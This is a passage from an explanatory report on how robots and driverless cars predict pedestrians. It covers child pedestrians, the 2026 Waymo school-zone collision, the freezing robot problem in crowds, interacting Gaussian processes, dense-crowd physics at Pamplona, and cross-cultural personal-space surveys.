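The PIE figures need particular caution because only about 17 of the dataset's 1,835 pedestrians (0.9%) are children. Most forecasting errors were small but a few were very large, so one or two bad forecasts could account for much of the difference between children and adults. In tests that compare the ranking of the errors instead of their average, the difference was often not statistically significant on PIE or TITAN.

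The study also measures errors in pixels, so the same mistake in metres produces a larger error when the person is closer to the camera. If labellers recognise children mainly when they are near, the children in the data will be closer on average than the adults, and the errors for children will look larger even if the predictor forecasts both equally well. The study therefore makes it plausible that predictors do worse with children, but leaves the size of the gap very uncertain.

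Developers often can't check for such a gap in their own data. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) reports that major driving datasets such as nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's have no age labels. If children are only 1% of the people recorded, a predictor could be wrong about every child and its average error would hardly change. Even an error margin that holds for 95% of pedestrians could fail for all the children.

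One remedy is to train a predictor on data from children. Yoo, Park and colleagues did this in *Proactive Prediction of Child Pedestrian Trajectories Using Trajectory Unified Transformer (TUTR) Models*, using 1,351 tracks from Korean videos of children behaving dangerously in school zones. The children walked in driveways, fought, opened umbrellas or suddenly appeared in the road. The predictor used eight frames to forecast the next twelve, giving several possible paths with a probability for each.

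The average displacement error (ADE) was almost the same for every kind of behaviour, between 3.53 and 3.61 in units that the paper doesn't state. The probability that the predictor gave to its best path varied much more. Yoo and colleagues also used a score that adds (1 − p)² to the ADE, where p is that probability. This penalty was 0.04 for walking in driveways, so p was about 0.8, and 0.6 for sudden appearances, so p was about 0.2. When a child suddenly appeared, one of the predicted paths was about as close as usual, but the predictor had given it a low probability. A planner that considered only the most probable path would have prepared for the wrong one.

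The videos were re-enactments, and a child told to run into the road may not run like one chasing a ball. Yoo and colleagues did not test the predictor on adults or compare it with one trained on adults, so it is unclear how much the children's data helped.

### Children who judge traffic differently

More data would not help much if a robot's model of people can't describe what children do. Pu and colleagues cite research that children behave less predictably than adults and cross through shorter gaps in traffic. A Boltzmann model can describe less predictable behavior with a lower rationality parameter, β, which makes choices more random. But if a child regularly steps out in front of a car that an adult would wait for, the child's choices aren't especially random, so lowering β would not describe them well.

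Suppose a pedestrian can either cross or wait, and the model's costs are based on adults, who usually wait when the next car is 3 s away. The model then assigns crossing a higher cost than waiting. With a high β, it gives crossing a probability close to zero. Lowering β raises that probability, but only to one half, at β = 0. If a child would cross in front of such a car three times out of four, no value of β can match that behavior. The engineer has to change the costs or add a term for how fast the child thinks the car is going.

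Pu and colleagues model the child's judgement in less detail. A vision-language model describes the scene in a picture from the car, and a language model uses this description to infer whether the pedestrian will yield and whether they are a child, an adult or a senior. The controller then brakes with a different safety margin for each age group. In simulation, these margins reduced dangerous encounters with children by 60% compared with using one margin for everybody.

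Some of that reduction is expected because a car that leaves more room for someone will have fewer close encounters with them. The researchers also programmed how the simulated children behaved. The approach is appealing because the car doesn't have to drive as slowly around adults. However, the larger margin applies only if the system detects the child and gets the age group right, so it would not protect children the camera misses.

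### Children who want a reaction

In a Japanese shopping mall, children followed a robot around, persistently blocked its way and insulted it, and some kicked or punched it. A robot that models people as walkers with destinations will misread this behaviour. When it steers left to get around a boy and he steps left too, his step looks like a failed attempt to avoid the robot. The robot may then wait for him to continue to his destination, when he is actually trying to block it.

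The cost formula from Mavrogiannis and colleagues' survey can't describe the boy either, because it assumes that people prefer to stay out of each other's way, and this boy wants to get in the way. The formula would fit his behaviour only if the weight on the social cost were negative. Adults sometimes behave like this too. For example, museum visitors tried to force RHINO towards a staircase.

The researchers in the mall used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse occurs, rather than trying to infer what each child wanted. The model estimated the probability of abuse from how long people had been interacting with the robot, how crowded the area was, and whether children or adults were nearby. The robot could not measure age, so it classified people as children or adults by height, with the cutoff at 1.4 m, roughly the height of a ten-year-old. It combined the model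 with a simulation of how nearby pedestrians would move. When the estimated risk became too high, it moved to a place with more people or taller people, where an adult might intervene. This reduced the abuse in trials in the mall.

Height is a convenient proxy for age because the sensors that track people can measure it, but it misclassifies tall children and short adults. An adult in a wheelchair is usually below 1.4 m too, so the robot could avoid wheelchair users unnecessarily.

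Over 13 days, researchers interviewed 23 children aged 5 to 9 who had seriously abused the robot, including by touching or hitting it, to find out why they did it. Most said they were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed what they were doing. Most also thought of the robot as human-like, and about half believed it could perceive the abuse. Because the interviews covered only children who had seriously abused the robot, we can learn little from them about the other children who stopped to look.

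If a child is curious about how the robot will react, any movement it makes in response is part of the attraction. Dodging him may encourage him to block it again, and predicting his next step more accurately won't make him lose interest. Leaving early probably works because it keeps the game from starting, although some children might enjoy chasing the robot even more.

This solution mostly disadvantages children who would have done no harm. They lose the chance to talk to a robot meant to interact with the public in the mall, and a lost child may be the visitor who most needs its help. A robot that keeps away from children also records fewer of them, so its next predictor will have even less data on how they behave. On a narrow pavement outside a school, there may be no taller people for the robot to move towards. A better robot would distinguish a child who is watching from one who is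 about to hit it, but it would have to infer what the child wants, and the mall model was designed to work without that inference.

### The child behind the car

Prediction also fails when the robot cannot see the child. If a child is standing behind a van, the robot has no track to extend and no posture to interpret, so even a perfect model of children's movements would not help. The robot can only estimate how likely it is that somebody is there, based on the place and time of day, and slow down accordingly.

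A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows the difference. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 am, an empty Waymo car turned into a side street just after dropping off a passenger in front of an elementary school. In the opposite lane, five cars were queuing at a stop sign. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, walked to its front and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

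In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo stated that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model of human drivers, a fully attentive person would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The NTSB's account does not give an impact speed, but if Waymo's figures are right, the car's fast reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

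Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, argues that Waymo chose the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects that the company's model starts when the child becomes visible, so it doesn't account for whether a careful driver would already have slowed outside a school at drop-off time, when children stepping out from between cars are ordinary. He told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver might also have taken another route, and that older drivers have better safety records than young ones despite their slower reflexes.

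Waymo's own figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a lower speed would have helped. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the square of its speed falls by the same amount with every metre. The car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before it reached her, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. If it had braked at the same point and at the same rate from 15.9 mph, the square root of 253, it would have stopped just as it reached her. From 15 mph, it would have stopped short of her. The part of the school zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet before the crash site.

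The same calculation for Waymo's attentive human gives 17² − 14² = 93, so that driver could have stopped in time from 9.6 mph. The actual limit is somewhat higher, because a slower car also travels less far before the driver brakes. Slowing to 10 mph beforehand would therefore have prevented the collision even with human reactions, assuming the girl appeared at the same distance in front of the car. Had she appeared a metre closer, both the Waymo car and the human driver would have needed to be going slower still.

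The calculation supports Koopman's argument that speed before the emergency matters, but it also shows that a car that reacts quickly may need only a little extra caution. The Waymo car was already driving 8 mph below the 25 mph limit that applied where it hit her. This may have been deliberate caution, or the car may still have been picking up speed after the turn.

The right comparison also depends on the question. William Riggs, who directs a research initiative on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, pointed out in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit, unlike many people driving through school zones, and that a faster car would have done more harm. That helps answer whether replacing ordinary drivers with robotaxis would make children safer. A careful driver is the better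 standard for judging whether this car drove well enough.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, asks in its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time and place, a question close to Koopman's. The document notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB describes it as waiting in the queue. Either way, a driver could have guessed that children were getting out.

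Neither investigation appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB has not published a probable cause, and a Reuters report of 9 November, carried in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions the NHTSA investigation but gives no outcome. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

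### Planning for someone who may not be there

Waymo (2026) has since introduced ReD, a newer model of human drivers, as a benchmark for careful and competent collision avoidance. ReD is based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act partly to reach their goals and partly to reduce their uncertainty about things they can't observe. Such a benchmark would answer Koopman's objection only if it also covered how fast the driver should be going before anyone appears.

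*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses the same theory to control a car approaching an obstacle that may hide a pedestrian. The car's computer keeps a large set of possible scenes, some with a pedestrian behind the obstacle and some without, and weights each by how well it fits what the sensors detect.

A simple version of this method rules out a hidden pedestrian too soon. In many of the imagined scenes, the pedestrian walks into view. When the sensors detect nobody there, the computer gives those scenes less weight, and its estimate that someone is behind the obstacle gradually falls toward zero, even though the sensors have never seen that space. If the chance of a hidden child is 1% and the parked van conceals 90% of the places where the child could be, seeing nobody should lower the estimate only to about 0.9%. Chen and colleagues therefore keep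 moving the imagined pedestrian back to the starting position until the car has a clear view of that position.

When the computer compares possible movements for the car, it has a small share of the imagined pedestrians suddenly rush forward, turn back or freeze. The car is then likely to travel at a speed that allows for these cases. In simulation, it slowed before anyone was visible and had fewer collisions than systems that reacted only to pedestrians they could detect.

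The method still needs a starting estimate of how likely a hidden pedestrian is. If the estimate is too low, the car drives past the school as it would on any other street, and if it is too high everywhere, the car slows down for every parked van. The right number for the same row of cars may be hundreds of times higher at 8:30 on a school day than on a Sunday night. Recorded collisions are too rare to estimate it from, so engineers would need to count how often children step out between cars, including all the times when nothing happens. A pavement robot has a similar problem at blind corners and doorways, but its mistakes are less dangerous because it can stop much sooner than a car.

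Traffic law sometimes removes the need to predict what a child will do. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights whether or not they can see a child, because one may be about to walk out from in front of it. Waymo's cars have had trouble following even this rule. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo changed its software in November 2025, but Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after that, and in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

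## Why do robots stop or get in the way in crowds?

A car loses only a few seconds by slowing down in case there is a child behind a van, but a robot that allows for thirty people in a station concourse in the same way may not get across at all. It tries to keep clear of everywhere those people could be in the next few seconds, and in a crowd those places soon cover the whole floor. The robot then stops and waits for a gap, or makes a long detour along the walls. Roboticists call both the stops and the needless detours the freezing robot problem.

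### How caution fills a corridor

Suppose a woman is walking towards a robot down the middle of a corridor 4 m wide, twice the width of the one in the earlier examples. The standard deviation of her predicted position grows by 0.3 m every second. The robot must stay at least two standard deviations away from the prediction, which is 1.8 m after 3 s. She and the robot each extend 0.3 m from their centres, so the robot's centre must be at least 1.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 2.4 m from her predicted position on either side. This rules out a band 4.8 m wide, which is wider than the corridor.

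The last free path disappears even sooner, because the robot's centre can't come within 0.3 m of a wall. That leaves 1.7 m on each side of the woman's line. The forbidden distance after t seconds is 0.6 + 0.6t metres, which reaches 1.7 m after about 1.8 s.

When a robot meets one person, its uncertainty about where she will be when they pass shrinks as she gets closer, until there is a clear strip along each wall. In a crowd, someone else is always still 3 s away, and the uncertainty about where that person will be can still block the robot's way.

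The robot could look less far ahead. With a forecast of only 1 s, it would have a strip half a metre wide on each side. But a robot moving at 1.5 m/s and a woman walking towards it at 1.4 m/s close 2.9 m in a second, and the robot in the braking calculation had to start reacting when she was 4.1 m away, so a 1 s forecast would be too short. *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) describes a robot that estimates how cooperative the people around it are, then uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to decide how far ahead to plan.

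### Why perfect forecasts do not help

Trautman and Krause argued in 2010 that better forecasts of each person could never be enough to prevent freezing. Many researchers tried this approach because uncertainty about people's movements seems a natural explanation for the problem. Trautman gives the full argument in his doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech).

Suppose the robot knows exactly where everybody will walk, and it chooses the path with the lowest total of length plus a penalty for each collision. Since everyone else's path is fixed, the robot can only use the floor they leave free. Each additional person takes up some of that floor and frees none of it, so the robot's best path can only get worse. Uncertainty adds to the problem because the robot has to treat each person as taking up more of the floor, but removing that uncertainty doesn't free the floor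 people actually use.

For example, if four people 0.6 m wide walk abreast along the 4 m corridor with their centres 1 m apart, the gaps between them are 0.4 m. A robot 0.6 m wide can't fit through, however well it predicts their paths, and would have to back out of the corridor. But people routinely make room for one another, and if the two in the middle each moved 20 cm outwards, the gap between them would grow to 0.8 m.

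The argument assumes that a "perfect" forecast is one fixed before the robot chooses its path. Trautman's solution is to forecast how people would respond to each thing the robot might do, which would avoid this flaw.

### Forecasting the robot along with the people

His method, interacting Gaussian processes, predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. Here the curves are walking paths, and the computer learns from recorded tracks how straight and smooth they tend to be. The probability of a combined future is

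P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(first person's path) × P(second person's path) × …

The term ψ links what would otherwise be separate forecasts by making futures unlikely if they bring two bodies too close together. In one version, ψ contains a factor of 1 − exp(−d² ÷ 2γ) for every pair of bodies at every moment, where d is the distance between them and γ sets how far apart they need to be.

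Suppose the robot and the woman are heading straight for each other. Each might keep going straight (probability 0.5), move 30 cm to their own right (0.35) or move 60 cm to their own right (0.15). Let γ be 0.25 m², and consider only the moment when they pass.

| Robot moves | Woman moves | Probability before ψ | Factor for distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 cm | 0 | 0.175 | 0.16 | 0.029 |
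| 60 cm | 0 | 0.075 | 0.51 | 0.038 |
| 30 cm | 30 cm | 0.123 | 0.51 | 0.063 |
| 60 cm | 30 cm | 0.053 | 0.80 | 0.042 |
| 60 cm | 60 cm | 0.023 | 0.94 | 0.021 |

In the most probable future, both move 30 cm. (The table leaves out rows that swap the robot and the woman, because their products are the same.) The robot carries out the first step of its part and then recalculates. A robot that predicted her motion separately would expect her to keep going straight and would move 60 cm itself.

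Joint prediction starts by assuming cooperation, but observations can overrule that assumption. If the woman keeps coming straight on, perhaps because she is reading a message, the rows in which she moves become unlikely and the 60 cm dodge becomes the best remaining option. But the robot discovers this later than one that never expected her to help.

The computation required grows quickly with the number of people and time steps. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, shows that covering the possible combinations by random sampling takes on the order of 2²ⁿᵀ samples for n people and T time steps, or 2¹⁰⁰ for five people and ten steps. His later method searches over families of paths, such as passing a given person on the left or the right, which reduces the number to the order of 2⁵, or 32. It also separates a person's intention (the path they prefer) from their flexibility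 (how far they will depart from that path to let somebody through).

Another weakness is that an engineer writes ψ by hand. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Vemula, Muelling and Oh, 2017) instead presents a model that learns the interaction from recordings of pedestrians. The model divides the area around each person into a grid, counts the people in each cell, and learns how the person's velocity depends on these counts and on their goal. It outperformed an existing method on longer forecasts, though the test used recordings rather than a robot among people.

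Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, use reinforcement learning and identify a second reason why robots get stuck. A crowd hides the walls and corners a robot uses to locate itself on its map. Their robot then heads for a place with plenty of recognisable corners, chosen partly for how easily the robot can reach it through the crowd.

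### Three months in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested joint prediction in a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a robot tried to cross 6 m of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Signs on the doors warned diners about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. In crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, diners hardly noticed an early, low version of the robot. People can't make room for a robot they haven't seen, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.

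An operator followed the robot and stopped it if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was doing anything to avoid a collision. Such a run counted as unsafe. The main comparison was between three planners:

| Planner | Expects people to make room | Considers several destinations | Unsafe runs | Unsafe share | Share adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | No | Yes | 80 of 126 | 63% | 63% |
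| Interacting Gaussian processes | Yes | No | 25 of 89 | 28% | 42% |
| The same with multiple goals | Yes | Yes | 21 of 108 | 19% | 32% |

The last column adjusts for crowd density because the noncooperative planner happened to face denser crowds. It applies each planner's unsafe rate at each density level to the mix of crowds that the noncooperative planner met. After this adjustment, expecting cooperation cut the share of unsafe runs roughly in half, compared with a cut of more than two thirds in the raw figures. The adjusted figures are rough because some density levels had only two or three runs.

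They still support Trautman and colleagues' conclusion that modeling how people make room matters more than modeling where each person is going. The noncooperative planner's model included the eating stations and how people moved between them. It still couldn't find a way through, so the robot crept along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough to avoid collisions.

Trautman was the operator in every run, so he was judging his own method and presumably knew which planner was controlling the robot. His presence a few metres away may also have affected how people moved, though the team tried to keep this effect the same for all planners.

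They also tested a simpler robot that only drove straight ahead, at the highest speed it predicted would avoid a collision for the next half second. It was always safe, but in crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre it stood still and never got through.

Joint prediction also failed in the densest crowds. In the two densest groups of runs, the best planner was unsafe five times out of five. The paper's summary nevertheless describes it as comparable to a person driving the robot by remote control at densities near 1 person per square metre. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), gives that density as 0.8, which fits the results better. The human drivers also found it extremely hard to get through crowds denser than 0.8.

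It is hard to tell how far newer robots have moved the limit. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities or test the robot in crowds denser than those it was developed for.

### Is the robot imposing on people?

A robot that relies on people to step aside uses their effort to do its job. Someone walking through a cafeteria hasn't agreed to help deliver a parcel, and some people, such as a man on crutches or a woman steering a double pushchair, can't easily get out of the way.

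Trautman considered a much more extreme version, in which the robot predicts how people will respond to whatever path it picks by assuming they will all give way. He rejected it because the robot would expect a gap to open wherever it drove, making it "obnoxious" and potentially dangerous. Joint prediction instead treats the robot as one more walker, with no more right to the space than anyone else.

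It isn't obvious that a robot should have as much right to the space as a person. Some evidence supports this doubt. Stratton and colleagues found that people often didn't return a robot's cooperation and that a robot's efficiency tended to come at people's expense.

A robot that doesn't expect people to make room for it can impose on them more than one that does. The robot that crept along the cafeteria wall was in the way of anyone who wanted the buffet. Asking two people to move 20 cm seems a smaller imposition than blocking a corridor.

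Engineers can also change how much the robot moves out of the way. In the example of the woman and the robot, suppose the robot's probabilities for moving 0, 30 and 60 cm are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, while hers stay the same. In the most probable future, the robot then moves 60 cm and she moves 30 cm. This seems a better default for a machine running an errand, and it still doesn't require her to stand still or the robot to freeze. It won't help someone who can't move at all unless the robot recognises this in time.

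### How walkers behave as a crowd thickens

People who study crowds often start from density, because it affects movement whatever anyone intends. The basic regularity is the speed-density relation: people walk more slowly when there are more of them per square metre. Appert-Rolland, Nicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Vehicle and Pedestrian Collective Dynamics*, give an early version for cars that also illustrates the effect in people walking in single file:

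speed = (distance to the next person − body length) ÷ time gap

The time gap is how long a walker would take to reach the person ahead if that person suddenly stopped. Suppose it is 1 s and the body length is 0.4 m. Someone 1.8 m behind the next person then walks at 1.4 m/s, someone 1 m behind at 0.6 m/s, and someone 0.6 m behind at 0.2 m/s. These inputs are illustrative, and measured speeds at a given density differ between countries. A robot can use this relation to correct a straight-line forecast with little computation. For example, it can predict that a woman walking at full speed towards the back of a queue will slow down, without knowing what the queue is for.

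Density also determines whether the robot has room. If people stood on a square grid, the distance between neighbours would be one divided by the square root of the density.

| People per m² | Distance between centres | What happens at this density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.35 m | The simplest cafeteria robot stops getting through |
| 0.7 | 1.2 m | A robot 0.6 m wide just fits between people 0.6 m wide |
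| 0.8 | 1.1 m | Above this, all the cafeteria planners usually fail |
| 4 | 0.5 m | A confined crowd starts to move as a mass |
| 9 | 0.33 m | The densest spots at a festival in Pamplona |

Real crowds are uneven, so some gaps are larger. Still, the table suggests that the cafeteria robots failed at about the density where a robot can't fit unless somebody moves.

In moderately dense crowds, people respond much more to the time left before a collision than to their distance from others, according to recordings discussed in *Physics of anticipatory active matter, with application to crowd dynamics* (Raulin-Foissac and Nicolas, 2026). Two friends walking side by side half a metre apart aren't going to collide, so neither moves away. Two strangers 5.6 m apart, walking towards each other at 1.4 m/s each, would collide in 2 s, so they start adjusting. A robot that keeps a fixed distance from everybody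 will overreact to the friends and react late to the strangers.

Raulin-Foissac and Nicolas model each walker as planning a whole path, with uncertainty that grows further into the future. Beyond a certain time horizon, the walker stops tracking individuals and treats the crowd as an average. This approach might suit robots too, since they wouldn't need to mark an ever-wider area to avoid around a man who is still 5 s away.

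Crowds also organise themselves. People walking in opposite directions form lanes, which Helbing and Molnár simulated, even if nobody intends to. Someone who steps into an oncoming stream keeps meeting obstacles until they end up behind a person going their way. Appert-Rolland and colleagues note that lanes also form among tiny particles suspended in a liquid and driven in different directions. But simple models of people reacting to whoever is near them don't reproduce well how a crowd opens up to let somebody through, because the people in the crowd have to anticipate where that person is going.

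Streams of pedestrians that cross at an angle form stripes. In *Analyzing stripes in crossing pedestrian flows*, Nyczka and Mullick (2025) used recordings of 116 trials at the University of Rennes, with 36 volunteers on one day and 38 on another. In each trial, two groups walked through each other at one of seven angles from 0 to 180 degrees. For each pair of people from different groups, Nyczka and Mullick worked out who first reached the point where their paths crossed. This order reveals the stripes, because people in the same stripe all pass ahead of the same members of the other group and behind the same others. A robot crossing a busy concourse could use this order. If it joined a stripe going its way, the people ahead of it would already have opened a gap.

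### Following people without knowing where they are going

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, describe a robot built around this idea. It measures the position and velocity of everyone within range and makes no attempt to infer their goals. During training, software groups people who are near each other and moving at similar speeds in similar directions. The robot earns reward for progress towards its own goal, and also for matching a group:

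follow reward = speed match × direction match × exp(−d²)

Each match is 1 when the robot moves exactly like the group and falls towards 0 as their movements differ. The distance in metres to the group's nearest member is d. Only the best-matching group counts, so the robot can switch to another group when its current one heads another way. The trained policy picks a point to follow, and a separate controller steers towards it while avoiding people. The controller predicts each person's path as a short straight line.

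In tests with recorded and simulated pedestrians, this robot reached its goal more often and froze less than robots using the comparison methods. It also drove through crowds at a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka without further training.

The reward has the side effect of encouraging the robot to follow people closely. Its distance term is 0.78 at half a metre, about three times the 0.24 at 1.2 m, the edge of Hall's personal zone. Only the controller's safety cost counteracts this. People may not mind a stranger walking half a metre behind them in a packed exhibition hall, but a robot doing it on a quiet pavement would be unnerving.

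Robots can also learn to follow people without being rewarded for it. In *Learning to Represent Surroundings, Anticipate Motion and Take Informed Actions* (2024), a robot swerved early to avoid one group and followed another that it predicted would move out of its way, because following was the most efficient way through.

A robot can even model a crowd without modelling each person in it. *A Lightweight Crowd Model for Robot Social Navigation* (2025) divides the floor into cells and describes each by the density of people, their average velocity and how much their velocities vary. A dense cell with little variation is part of a stream that the robot can join, but if the variation is high, people are going in all directions and the robot should probably stay out. This takes four numbers per cell, however many people are in it.

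All these methods need a flow of people to follow. The Caltech cafeteria rarely had one, because people were criss-crossing between the pizza, the drinks and the tills. The robot could not follow anyone for more than a few steps, so it had to negotiate with individuals. A robot that follows a flow also has to detect when the flow is heading somewhere the robot shouldn't go, such as down a flight of stairs.

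### When the crowd moves the people

At extreme densities, people's intentions no longer determine where they go. The best measurements come from the opening ceremony of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, where more than 5,000 people pack into a square of about 50 m by 20 m. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed it from nearby buildings in four different years for *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025).

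Before the ceremony, the average crowd density rose steadily to almost 6 people per square metre, with up to 9 in places. The movement changed abruptly about half an hour before the opening, when the average passed 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre. Groups of hundreds of people began to drift together, first one way and then another, and each person traced a rough circle in about 18 s. Nobody was giving a signal, and there was no sign of people deliberately pushing; they were mostly trying to protect themselves.

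The speed-density relation does not hold here, as Gu and colleagues found no correlation between how dense a spot was and how fast people in it moved. The time people took to complete a circle was instead proportional to the width of the space, and each half of the crowd circled faster when security staff split it in two. By that rule, a crowd that takes 18 s to circle in a space 23 m wide would take about 8 s in one 10 m wide.

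A robot's usual human model is useless in such a crowd. A woman may want to reach the town hall, but her next few seconds depend on the hundreds of bodies pressing on hers. Gu and colleagues therefore treat the crowd as a continuous material, much as engineers treat water without following its molecules:

dv/dt = −γv + p − ku

Here v is the crowd's velocity and u is its displacement from rest. The first term is drag from the ground, with strength set by γ (unrelated to the γ in ψ). The last term is the force of the walls and packed bodies pushing back, and p is the force people's feet exert as they keep their balance and move. A second equation describes how p changes. Movement tends to align p with the velocity, which keeps the crowd moving, but another effect turns p away from the velocity. The velocity then turns to follow p, p turns further, and the crowd moves in circles, with clockwise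 and anticlockwise equally likely.

The model reproduces the measured motion without assuming anything about what people want, so predicting the movement doesn't require knowing any individual's intention. Why p turns away is still unclear, according to Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025), so human reactions may well be part of the cause.

Gu and colleagues found the same circling in video of the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany, where 21 people died in a crush in 2010. The crowd there had a density of about 8 people per square metre. Its motion was regular, although survivors and observers had described it as turbulent.

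The comparison also shows that circling alone doesn't make a crowd deadly, since the San Fermín ceremony has no record of serious injuries. Physics Today suggests that the exits explain the difference. Pamplona's square has side streets that relieve the pressure, while the Love Parade crowd was in a narrow entrance. A moving group can weigh more than 10 tonnes, and if it meets a wall, the people against the wall have nowhere to go.

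### Should a robot be there at all?

Gu and colleagues propose using the circling in crowds this dense as an early warning. It begins while people are still moving by less than the width of a body, and software can detect it in ordinary video without tracking anyone. But a camera on a balcony can do this, and it would have a better view than a robot on the ground.

A robot in the crowd would also be a hazard. A robot 0.6 m across takes up 0.28 m² of floor, enough space for 1.7 people at a density of 6 people per square metre. Its body is hard and may be low enough to trip over, and someone who falls in such a crowd may not be able to get up. Stopping would not make the robot safe, because the people around it can't choose to walk past. If it stopped in one of Pamplona's side streets, it would block the route that relieves the pressure.

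So a robot should leave long before the density reaches 4 people per square metre. The cafeteria evidence suggests it may be unable to leave safely once the density passes about 0.8, so it has to act on a forecast of the crowd's density. At Pamplona, density rose by about 1 person per square metre every 15 minutes towards the end, which would give a robot on the edge of the square time to leave if it were monitoring the trend.

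Researchers have given little attention to routing robots around crowds. *Safe mobility support system using crowd mapping and avoidance route planning* (2026) observes that studies of crowd navigation generally assume the robot has to go through, and it proposes mapping crowded areas and planning a route around them. It also notes that identifying a crowd requires considering the width of the passage as well as the number of people. A robot can easily avoid ten people in a square, but it should take another street if those people are in a narrow alley.

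## How far do personal space and walking habits differ between cultures?

A robot on a quiet street can usually choose how much room to leave people, and the right amount may depend on the country. Many robots use Hall's distances, which he based mainly on one group of Americans. Hall thought culture shaped such distances more than anything else did. He distinguished "contact" cultures in southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries, where people stand close and touch often, from "noncontact" cultures in North America, northern Europe and Asia. Many of the early studies that tested this division compared foreign and American students in the United States.

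### What people say they want

In *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) surveyed 8,943 people in 42 countries, recruited in shopping malls, through advertisements and through personal contacts. Each participant saw a drawing of two figures, A and B, above a scale from 0 to 220 cm. They imagined being A and marked how close B could come before a conversation became uncomfortable, first if B was a stranger, then an acquaintance, then a person close to them.

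The personal space people wanted differed significantly between countries, but the differences did not match Hall's groupings. Lifehacker lists Saudi Arabia, which is in Hall's contact group, with Romania, Hungary, Turkey and Uganda among the countries where people wanted the most space.

The order of the countries also depended on who was approaching. Romanians wanted to stand farthest from strangers but were among the closest with people they knew well, according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). Only 56 Romanians took part, so their exact rank is uncertain. Preferences also varied with climate. For each extra degree of average temperature, people let strangers come about 0.8 cm closer but kept people they were close to about 1.3 cm farther away. So an engineer can't use a single "close" to "distant" setting for each country. The robot would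 also need to know whether people regard it as a stranger.

The study's overall averages may not be averages, which is a reason for caution about using them in a robot's settings. Sorokowska and colleagues report 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close people. After rounding, these figures match the intercepts of the statistical models in the same article. An intercept is a model's prediction when every predictor is zero, which here seems to mean a newborn in a country with an average temperature of zero. The intercepts have standard errors of 21 to 27 cm, far too large for averages of nearly 9,000 answers. In a country averaging 15 degrees, the temperature term alone would lower the figure for strangers by 12 cm, so the true average could be well below 135 cm.

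The article doesn't separate the variation between countries from the variation within them, but its estimates imply that the distance people want from strangers would differ by about 12 cm between two countries 15 degrees apart in average temperature. Lehmann and colleagues found a standard deviation of 11 cm in how close different Czechs walked up to a small robot. If those distances follow a bell curve, two Czechs picked at random would differ by about 13 cm on average. The comparison is loose, because people in one study marked their preferred distance from a human stranger on paper, while those in the other walked up to a machine. Still, it suggests that a robot that knows someone's country would remain uncertain about much of what determines the distance that person wants.

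People may also not keep the distances they mark on paper, as Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge. Their question didn't give the other person's sex, and answering for all three relationships together may have led people to make their answers differ more. The question was about distance during conversation, so the answers are weak evidence about how close a robot may drive past someone.

Preferences can also change quickly. Zager Kocjan, Zupančič and colleagues (2024) compared nearly 14,000 answers from two international surveys, one from two years before the COVID-19 pandemic and the other from May and June 2021. Preferred distances had risen by 54% worldwide. An engineer who had set a robot's distances by country before the pandemic would have needed to revise them all, and may need to do so again if preferred distances have since fallen.

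### How much room people want from a robot

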